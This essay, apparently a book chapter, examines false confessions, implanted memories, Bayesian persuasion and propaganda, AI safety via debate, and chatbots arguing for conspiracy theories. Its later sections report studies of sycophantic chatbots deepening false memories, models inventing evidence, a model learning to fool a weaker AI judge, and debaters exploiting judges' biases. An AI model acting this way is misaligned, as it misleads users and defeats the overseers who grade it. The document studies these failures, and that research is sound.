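A more serious limitation is that anyone typing quickly could hit the wrong key without noticing, so the students' memories were weak evidence of their innocence even before anyone accused them. When later researchers used the same method with a less plausible accusation, confessions fell from 59% to 13%. Killing one's own mother and forgetting it is even less plausible, so the original experiment can't show how often a murder suspect would come to believe he was guilty. It does show that false evidence from one apparently honest witness can convince innocent people of their guilt within minutes.

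The review *False Confessions*, whose corresponding author is the forensic psychiatrist Michael Welner, raises this objection against the field in general, arguing that students in staged exercises don't face the pressures of a real criminal investigation. Reid, a company that trains police in interrogation, hosts the review on its website. The difference in pressure could make real suspects either less or more susceptible than students. A murder suspect has far more to lose by confessing, but he may also face many hours of questioning by people who seem certain that he is guilty.

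Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade (2009) accused innocent people of a more deliberate act, taking money they weren't entitled to during a computer gambling game, and used stronger evidence. Some participants saw a video doctored to show them doing it, while others were only told that a video existed. Those who saw the video were more likely to come to believe they had taken the money. The researchers had to edit real footage, which AI tools have since made much easier.

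Steven Frenda and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of exhaustion. They accused 88 people of pressing a forbidden key, after half had slept and half had stayed up all night. When first asked to sign a confession, 50% of the sleepless group signed, compared with 18% of the rested group. Mercier and the defenders of default acceptance disagree about whether tired people are easier to persuade. The main result doesn't settle this, because a tired person might sign a confession without believing it, just to go home and sleep.

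### Whether the belief lasts

In 1997, Ofshe and Richard Leo proposed calling these "persuaded false confessions" rather than "internalized" ones, because they thought the suspect's belief was usually temporary and never fully absorbed. The suspect says "I must have" and "I probably did", and often becomes sure of his innocence again once he is away from the interrogators. Ofshe and Leo were probably right about most cases, and Crowe, who knew he was inventing the details, fits their description well.

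Kassin and colleagues reply with cases in which the belief lasted. In Iceland in the 1970s, police held six suspects in solitary confinement over two disappearances, and all six confessed to murder. Five of them came to distrust their memories profoundly, and their belief in their guilt lasted between a month and several years. In Beatrice, Nebraska, four people confessed to a murder after hearing that evidence implicated them and after a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed the memory. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, but two still had vivid "memories" of committing the crime.

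The Beatrice case is some of the best evidence that a persuader can give someone a lasting false belief. By the end, nobody was threatening the two or offering them anything for saying they were guilty, and they still held their false memories despite physical proof of their innocence. But they had spent many years as convicted murderers, so other people had kept confirming the belief long after the interrogation ended, which Schein would have called refreezing.

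A temporary belief in one's own guilt can do nearly as much damage as a lasting one. A jury could still convict Reilly after he stopped believing he was guilty, because the police had his confession on tape.

### Implanted childhood memories

Researchers can't ethically convince innocent people that they committed murder, so they have mostly studied milder false memories. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people four stories about their childhoods, supposedly supplied by a relative. One story, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was false. After two interviews, the researchers judged that six of the 24 had formed a memory of it.

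Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people. They first asked a relative of each person whether that person had ever got lost in a shopping centre, and excluded 63 people who might have. They then wrote a false story for each participant using real details from the relative. In one, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle of a shop in Charleville, loses her mother and cries until an elderly lady helps. Participants wrote down what they remembered, then discussed it in two video interviews over the next few weeks. The interviewers were friendly but kept asking for more, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

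The researchers judged that 35% of participants had a false memory by the end, 27% a partial one and 8% a full one. Only 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost, but another 52% believed it had happened without remembering it. So about two thirds accepted a false claim about their own past.

The participants' belief was reasonable. Most people know what happened to them at the age of five mainly because their families told them, and these participants thought the information came from their own relative. On Burge's view, they were entitled to believe it. Crowe similarly accepted the detectives' account without remembering anything.

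Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin argued that 35% is much too high. According to Drouin and colleagues, Andrews and Brewin reread the transcripts of the 43 people counted as having false memories and looked for six core details, such as crying and the elderly lady. On average, these people recalled fewer than 1.5 of the six, and about half described a different event that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate could be as low as 4%.

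Loftus's group and members of the original team replied that real memories are also patchy and mixed with other events, so missing details don't prove that nobody had a false memory. They also criticized the choice of the six details. One was the child's age, which none of the people with full memories mentioned. The figure therefore depends heavily on how much someone must recall to count as remembering, but even the lowest estimate is above zero.

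Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) ran the experiment that most closely resembled a police interrogation. They told students that their parents had described a crime the student committed between the ages of 11 and 14, such as an assault or a theft, that led to contact with the police. Over three interviews, the researchers used social pressure, long silences, supposedly incontrovertible evidence and guided imagining. They reported that 70% of these students formed detailed false memories of a crime.

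Wade and colleagues then recoded the same data using two established schemes, and found false memories in only 26% to 30% of students. Many of the remaining students had accepted that the event happened, speculated about it or pictured it, without claiming to remember it. The lower rate is close to the 30% that Alan Scoboria and colleagues found when they pooled eight earlier studies. It is the better estimate of false memories, but it could understate the risk of false confessions, because a suspect who accepts that he committed a crime may well confess without remembering it.

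*Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which highly plausible events produced many more false beliefs than implausible ones, but only when researchers said the event had happened once. Someone might accept that she had forgotten a single trip to a shop, but she would expect to remember at least one of many.

### False memories from chatbots

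In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could distort a witness's memory. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained false suggestions. One of these was about a security camera near the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

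Some people answered these questions in a survey, and others answered a simple chatbot that read them from a script. A third group talked with a generative chatbot that asked the same questions but was instructed to agree with each answer and elaborate on it. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed that the camera was there, mentioned the robbers' vehicle again and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group answered no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

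| Questioned by | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Right after the questioning, people who had talked with the generative chatbot made more than three times as many of these errors as the control group. Most of that difference came from the misleading questions, which a human interviewer could also ask. Compared with the scripted chatbot, which is a fairer comparison, the agreement and praise added about 10 percentage points. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is a form of sycophancy, which many chatbots show without being instructed to. In this experiment, it made people's own mistakes more convincing to them.

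The false memories didn't fade within a week, but the control group's errors nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 points to 16. The first memory test may have caused some of the control group's errors, since people could have confused details in its questions with details in the video.

Later experiments used chatbots that introduced the falsehoods themselves. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot that slipped false information into the conversation. The summary increased false memories, and the chatbot increased them significantly more. In another experiment by much the same group, which the MIT Media Lab summarizes, people looked at photographs and later saw either the originals again or altered versions.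 Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again.

The newest and largest result comes from researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington, who found that misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Witnesses who trust a summary more than themselves may answer from the summary, just as some of Asch's participants gave the majority's answer because they thought the majority was probably right. So even a fall that large doesn't necessarily mean that people's memories changed. In court the answer would be wrong either way, but a witness who still remembers the scene could correct herself when she learns that the summary was bad.

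The people in these chatbot studies had watched a stranger's robbery or read an article. None were accused of a crime, and they had little reason to resist a wrong detail. The studies don't show that a chatbot could convince an innocent person of their own guilt, as the police did with Reilly. But a chatbot could carry out parts of that process. It can repeat a false claim with complete confidence, ask someone to imagine it, and praise each new detail for as long as the person keeps talking.

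### What courts ask about a confession

American judges decide whether to admit a confession by asking whether the suspect gave it voluntarily. In *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of three Black men whom officers had beaten until they confessed. Police departments then moved from violence to psychological methods. Judges now consider all the circumstances together, including threats, promises, the length of the questioning, and the suspect's age and intelligence.

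Police lies to a suspect rarely make a confession inadmissible. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), police had falsely told a murder suspect that his cousin had confessed. The Supreme Court held that the lie was relevant but wasn't enough to make an otherwise voluntary confession inadmissible. Even when a trial judge wrongly admits an involuntary confession, *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) allows a higher court to uphold the conviction if it finds the error harmless.

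The voluntariness test suits compliant confessions. Courts use it to decide whether the police overcame the suspect's will, which a beating plainly does. Reilly's questioners didn't threaten him physically, and they told him several times that he could have a lawyer. By the end he was trying to help them. A lie acts on the suspect's beliefs, and a suspect who believes it completely may confess more willingly than one who has doubts. The test is therefore likely to miss the cases in which deception was most effective.

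Police trainers defend lying to suspects about evidence on the ground that guilty people often confess once they think the evidence against them is overwhelming, which is probably true. But a guilty suspect may notice that the police are bluffing because he remembers what he did, while an innocent suspect who trusts the police can check their claims only against a memory they are telling him to doubt.

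English law has a more useful test for confessions. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excludes a confession if anything said or done was likely to make it unreliable, and a judge can apply that rule even if the suspect was willing to talk. The Act came about partly because of a 1972 case in which police in London induced three boys aged 14 to 18 to confess to arson, and two of them also to killing a man named Maxwell Confait, and courts wrongly convicted all three.

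### Jurors, and the new limits on police lies

If a judge admits a false confession, the jury will probably believe it. Jurors tend to treat a confession as the most compelling evidence in a case, even when the defendant has withdrawn it, according to The Jury Expert. In a 1997 study by Kassin and Holly Sukel, cited in BCcampus' textbook chapter *Police Investigations, Interrogations, and Confession*, mock jurors were more likely to convict after reading a confession, even when they thought the police had coerced it and said it hadn't influenced them. Steven Drizin and Leo (2004) collected 125 proven false confessions and found that 81% of the defendants who went to trial were convicted. Their sample leaves out false confessions that nobody ever exposed, so the figure is only a rough guide.

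Jurors have some excuse for believing false confessions, because most people can't imagine confessing to a murder they didn't commit, and false confessions often contain details that seemingly only the killer could know. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett (2010) examined the false confessions of 40 people whom DNA later cleared and found such details in 38 of the cases. The police had presumably revealed them, deliberately or by accident. A sincere false memory can be convincing even without such details. Murphy and colleagues showed transcripts of their participants' false memories to about 1,000 mock jurors, who judged 39% of the transcripts to describe real memories, although the participants had claimed to remember the event only 14% of the time.

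A confession can also corrupt evidence that might have shown it was false. Kassin and colleagues describe research in which witnesses and forensic examiners changed their judgments after learning that someone had confessed. A juror may then think this evidence independently supports the confession, when much of it comes from the confession itself.

In some places, an innocent person who confessed can lose the right to compensation because the law holds him partly responsible for his own conviction. This is harsh even on people who lied under pressure. It is harder to justify for someone like Reilly, who told the police what he had come to believe after they deceived him. Kassin and colleagues recommend abolishing these rules.

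They also recommend recording every interrogation in full and banning false evidence. About 30 American states now require recordings for some or all crimes. Reilly testified several times in favour of such a law in Connecticut, according to The Lakeville Journal. A recording lets a court check whether the suspect or the police first mentioned each detail, though it can't stop the suspect from forming a false belief.

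Limits on police lying have come more slowly. Illinois and Oregon passed the first state laws against deceiving young suspects in 2021, and several other states have followed. In Illinois, a court must presume that a minor's confession is inadmissible if the police knowingly deceived him to get it, though prosecutors can try to rebut the presumption. A law like this would have helped Crowe, who was 14, but not Reilly, who was 18.

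## How an advocate can mislead a careful judge

The detectives who questioned Reilly lied to an exhausted teenager. A prosecutor would find it harder to mislead a judge, who is rested, knows the prosecutor wants a conviction, and can punish him for lying. Economists have worked out how much a prosecutor could still sway a judge who never makes a mistake in reasoning.

### A prosecutor who cannot lie

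In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he investigated.

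If he finds out nothing, the judge always acquits. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with a flawed test, which always reads "guilty" for guilty people and also reads "guilty" for innocent people with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test reads "guilty" | Test reads "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

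After a "guilty" reading, the judge's credence should be

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty, and half of the people she convicts are innocent. If the test flagged any more innocent people, a "guilty" reading would leave her below 0.5 and she would convict nobody.

The judge correctly believes that each person she convicts is as likely to be innocent as guilty. She is also no less accurate than she would have been without the prosecutor, but different people suffer from her mistakes. Without the prosecutor, she would have acquitted everyone and got 30 verdicts in 100 wrong by freeing the guilty. Now she gets 30 wrong by convicting the innocent.

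### What honest evidence cannot do

The prosecutor can't raise the judge's average credence, however he designs the test. Write p for her starting credence, P(s) for the chance of a reading s, and P(s | guilty) for the chance of that reading if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule gives her credence after the reading as

P(s | guilty) × p / P(s)

Her average credence is the sum of this over all possible readings, each weighted by P(s). P(s) cancels, leaving p times the sum of P(s | guilty). That sum is 1, because a guilty person must get some reading, so the average is p. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

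The advocate still gains because the verdict depends only on whether the judge's credence in guilt reaches 0.5. He loses nothing when it falls from 0.3 to 0, since she was going to acquit anyway. Her credence must average 0.3 across all cases, so those falls allow it to rise in others. The same constraint means that the chance of her credence reaching a threshold t is at most p/t, where p is her initial credence. For a threshold of 0.5, that is 60%. If she required 0.9, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases, and nine in ten of the people convicted would be guilty.

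The advocate faces a further limit, because the test lowers the judge's average credence that innocent defendants are guilty. It leaves her at 0.5 for three sevenths of them and at 0 for the rest, an average of about 0.21, down from 0.3. An honestly reported test whose error rates she knows cannot raise this average, even if her starting credence was wrong. An advocate can therefore use honest evidence to convince a careful listener of a falsehood in a particular case, but not to raise her average credence in false claims over many cases. Yet the chatbot that Costello and colleagues tested did raise average belief in conspiracy theories. Assuming the theories were false, the participants must have misjudged how the chatbot chose its evidence, or reasoned badly in some other way.

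### What real listeners don't know

The theory assumes that people understand how the information they receive was produced (Kamenica 2019), but real listeners often don't. Suppose the judge thinks the test flags only one innocent person in ten. A "guilty" reading then makes her 81% confident of guilt, although the true chance is still 50%. Reilly was in this position when the police told him that the polygraph didn't make mistakes.

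A wrong starting belief can mislead the judge in a similar way. Suppose she believes that 30% of defendants are guilty when only 10% are. A "guilty" reading still raises her estimate of guilt to 50%, but the true probability is about 21%. She would convict, and about four in five of the people she convicted would be innocent.

A real persuader may also know less than the prosecutor in the example. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know the prior chance of guilt. Robertson considers a judge who weighs losses more heavily than gains, and finds that a prosecutor who underestimates this can't persuade her at all. The economist Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, doubts that anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most real situations. These are good reasons to doubt that real persuaders find the best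 possible test, but a prosecutor can gain without finding it. With a test that flagged 20% of innocent people, he would still get convictions in 44% of cases.

### True studies and a false conclusion

Most persuaders, unlike the prosecutor, can withhold results they don't like. In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to answer the evidence that smoking causes cancer with their own research. The research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized the studies favouring the industry.

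*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this strategy. Scientists want to know whether a new treatment is better than an old one that works half the time. In one version, the new treatment works 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether the figure is 55% or 45%. Those who favour the new treatment test it, share their results with colleagues and update their credences by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests. They start out sceptical and hear from both some of the scientists and a propagandist, who reads every study and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly.

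Suppose 20 scientists each try the treatment on ten patients, and it works for 110 of the 200. In five of the studies, by bad luck, it works for only four of the ten patients. Each success multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. A policy maker who starts with a probability of 0.25 that the treatment is better and sees all 20 studies should end up at about 0.95. If she sees only the five bad ones and takes them at face value, she ends up at about 0.04.

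In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though nobody faked or suppressed a study. The propagandist did worse when policy makers listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when the studies were large. If a treatment works 55% of the time, about a quarter of ten-patient studies would make it look worse than a coin toss, but fewer than one in 1,000 studies of 1,000 patients would. Hiring more scientists often helped the propagandist if policy makers still listened to the same number, because it gave the propagandist more studies to use.

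Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs his own honest studies and publishes only the ones that suit him. He does best by making each study as small as possible. If he runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, he can publish about 450 failures and no successes. But passing on other people's work was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. A true finding can also serve as a distraction. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work drew attention to causes other than smoking.

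The model's policy makers are less rational than they first appear. They apply Bayes' rule correctly to each study, but they treat the propagandist's studies as if he had picked them at random. Someone who knew his method would also count the studies he had left out. If the treatment worked only 45% of the time, about ten of the 20 studies should have gone badly, and if it worked 55% of the time, about five should have. The propagandist presented five bad ones. A policy maker who knew that he would share every bad study should therefore move toward the truth, from 0.25 up to about 0.83, but only if she also knew that there were 20 studies in total.

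### When an opponent forces disclosure

An opponent can protect listeners who don't know how the persuader chose his evidence. If Marta's manager gives her five real studies in which the solvent did no harm, a union doctor who reads the same journals can give her the other 15.

Adding an opponent also changes the prosecutor's example. After a "guilty" reading, the judge is about to convict, so the defence has nothing to lose by ordering a better test. If the test confirms guilt, the defendant goes to prison, as he would have anyway, and if it clears him, he goes free. The same reasoning applies to the prosecutor whenever the judge is about to acquit. Whichever side is losing therefore has a reason to produce more evidence until the judge knows the truth.

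This argument holds only under several conditions. Both sides must be able to get the evidence, but a poor defendant may not be able to pay for a second test. Both must be unable to fake results. Their interests must be opposed on the question at issue. Two cigarette companies compete for customers, but both want to hide the link with cancer. The judge must also be able to understand what the two sides show her.

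Giving both sides equal time is not enough, because it can slow people's progress towards the truth. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant roughly equal time for each side. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this with a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the studies on the true side were stronger on average, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random. A real opponent would have insisted on reporting the other 15 studies too.

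### Two AIs before a weaker judge

People who train AI systems have a problem like the judge's. They reward a system for answers they approve of, and a system that knows more than they do might learn to give convincing answers instead of true ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the system an opponent. Two copies of an AI each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each copy's training rewards it for winning.

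The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training will favour honesty. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question, because the debaters narrow it down for her. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range, and after about 30 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check herself.

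With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations could in this way settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an enormous amount of time. However, Bob must be able to find the wrong half. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that finding it might take the honest debater an impossible amount of computation. They designed versions of the game in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a liar with vastly more.

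Irving and colleagues tested debate with a simple image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different answers by revealing a total of six pixels to the classifier, which saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the lying program had to name its false answer in advance, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time. When the lying program could change its answer during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of games.

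Neither program could misreport a pixel. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate over hidden evidence works only if the evidence the debaters reveal is genuine. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise assume that the prosecutor's evidence is genuine.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask the adviser questions.

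Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, so more than four in ten still chose the wrong answer. Those who heard from one adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement may be a return to the average.

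Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The published breakdown of sessions makes it possible to separate the advisers who were right from those who were wrong:

| Help from GPT-4o | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
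|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters | 63% | 70% |

The adviser moved people about as far towards falsehoods as towards the truth. It therefore had almost no truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive it is to argue for a true claim than to argue equally hard for a false one. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half switched to the wrong one.

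Debate did much better than a single adviser who was wrong, but clearly worse than one who was right. On these figures, a single adviser would beat debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time, assuming people reacted in the same way. Debate is therefore most useful when the judge has little reason to trust the adviser.

AI judges have produced more mixed results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

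*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second could criticize the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its criticisms. In the other two, the judge mostly summarized the objections as one more opinion and did less of its own checking than it did without a critic. Almost all the benefit came from the first criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

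In a later article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps once the judge is above some minimum level of ability. Cooperation may work better for judges below that level. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

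All these studies used AI systems that had not been trained to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that had. A Google DeepMind model solved maths problems and earned rewards when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. When the model worked alone, it learned to fool the judge, which accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. When a second copy of the model acted as a critic, earning rewards for getting solutions rejected, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and didn't then decline, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it.

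Earlier experiments had suggested that debate helps most when the debaters can see something the judge can't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that it helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, gave the judge the same information as the debaters on some tasks and found smaller and less consistent benefits. Part of debate's early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages. A single adviser can withhold such passages. In a 2023 experiment, many judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

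### When the dishonest side wins

A liar can win when the honest side can't show the decisive evidence. In the digit experiment, the liar was especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 contains strokes that a 5 lacks, so an honest program could have won by revealing a blank pixel where one of those strokes should be. But the rules allowed the programs to reveal only pixels with ink.

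Liars can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use a lot of jargon, include logical fallacies, or rely on information the reader had already seen. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. That figure may be too high for rhetorical tricks in general, because the researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But a real liar might also invent facts, which the debaters weren't allowed to do.

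People in this study were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this gap may reflect harder stories rather than an advantage to speaking first. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that was using a trick, and they were less likely than the others to vote for that side.

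AI debaters can discover such weaknesses without anyone telling them to. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's objections grew longer until the critic won almost every time. Well over half of the solutions were probably correct, so the critic must have talked the judge out of many right answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. They think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless someone restricts the debaters.

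Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of seven judges has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority vote will be right about 71% of the time. But if a debater finds a weakness that lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 29% of the time. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that AI debaters could steer their arguments towards errors that all the jurors share.

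In the study by Carro and colleagues, people read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence. The group's answer was right 65.3% of the time, and discussion among the human judges did not improve on this. AI judges who discussed a debate tended to give in to the majority, as Asch's students did. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

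## AI chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories

In an AI debate, each side can point out what the other has invented or left out, but most people who discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot hear only its side. They would be in less danger of being misled if false theories were much harder to argue for than the truth.

An early study suggested that chatbots could make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes trying to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, their belief fell 16.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than that of people who discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. Their belief had not recovered two months later.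 A fact-checker read 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

The study's exact figures are in some doubt. In *Science*, which published the study, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the article and the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that problems with the public dataset made some results hard to reproduce. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They have also extended the work to theories about events that are still unfolding, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026).

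The 2024 study left open whether a chatbot could convince people of a conspiracy theory as easily as it could talk them out of one. Costello and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans in four experiments published in 2026.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory and gave reasons both for believing it and for doubting it. The researchers used an AI program to screen out people who seemed to accept or reject the theory firmly. The program also restated the theory in one sentence, and only people who rated that sentence between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that would argue either for or against the theory.

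The researchers told the chatbot to make the most compelling case it could and to sound like a confident expert. In every experiment except the third, it was also allowed to invent evidence, whether it was arguing for or against the conspiracy theory. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, and the consent form warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted about five minutes, with the participant writing around 120 words and the chatbot around 820.

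Using undecided people made the comparison fairer. If one group had been firm sceptics and the other firm believers, a difference in the results could have come from the people instead of the arguments. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

### Belief rose about as far as it fell

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second used the standard model. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate claims.

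| | No safeguards | Standard model | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after arguments for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Belief after arguments against it | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims when arguing for it | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was not clearly better at lowering belief in conspiracy theories than at raising it. The model without safeguards raised belief by about 1.5 points more than it lowered it, but the uncertainty ranges from 1 point in favour of the truth to 4 points in favour of the conspiracy. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations.

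There was no control group, so the comparison assumes that belief would have stayed the same without a persuader. That assumption is probably close to correct, since belief fell by only 1% and 3% in the two main experiments of the 2024 study among people who talked about something else.

Very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this gap may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and the average participant started at 55, so more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise that far. If the rest of the gap is real, a chatbot can raise belief in a false theory about as easily as lower it, but can more easily get someone to abandon the theory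 completely than to embrace it.

When the chatbot argued for the conspiracy, participants in the first two experiments also rated its arguments as stronger and said it had told them more that they hadn't heard before. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was also telling them their instincts were sound.

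### Correcting the false claims

One participant in the second experiment thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it. The participant began talking about standing up to people in power and raised the estimate to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10%.

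Few people's beliefs swung this far, but average belief followed the same pattern. After the correction, it ended 5.8 points below where it had started in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second, so beliefs that a chatbot had just created were easy to undo.

The conditions were about as favourable to correction as possible. The correction came within minutes, and participants first had to confirm that they understood the AI had probably told them falsehoods. The correcting chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Someone misled outside the study would first have to suspect a problem, and whoever corrected them would have to guess which claims they had heard.

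### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

The accuracy instruction in the third experiment cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, so they now had a clear advantage over arguments for them.

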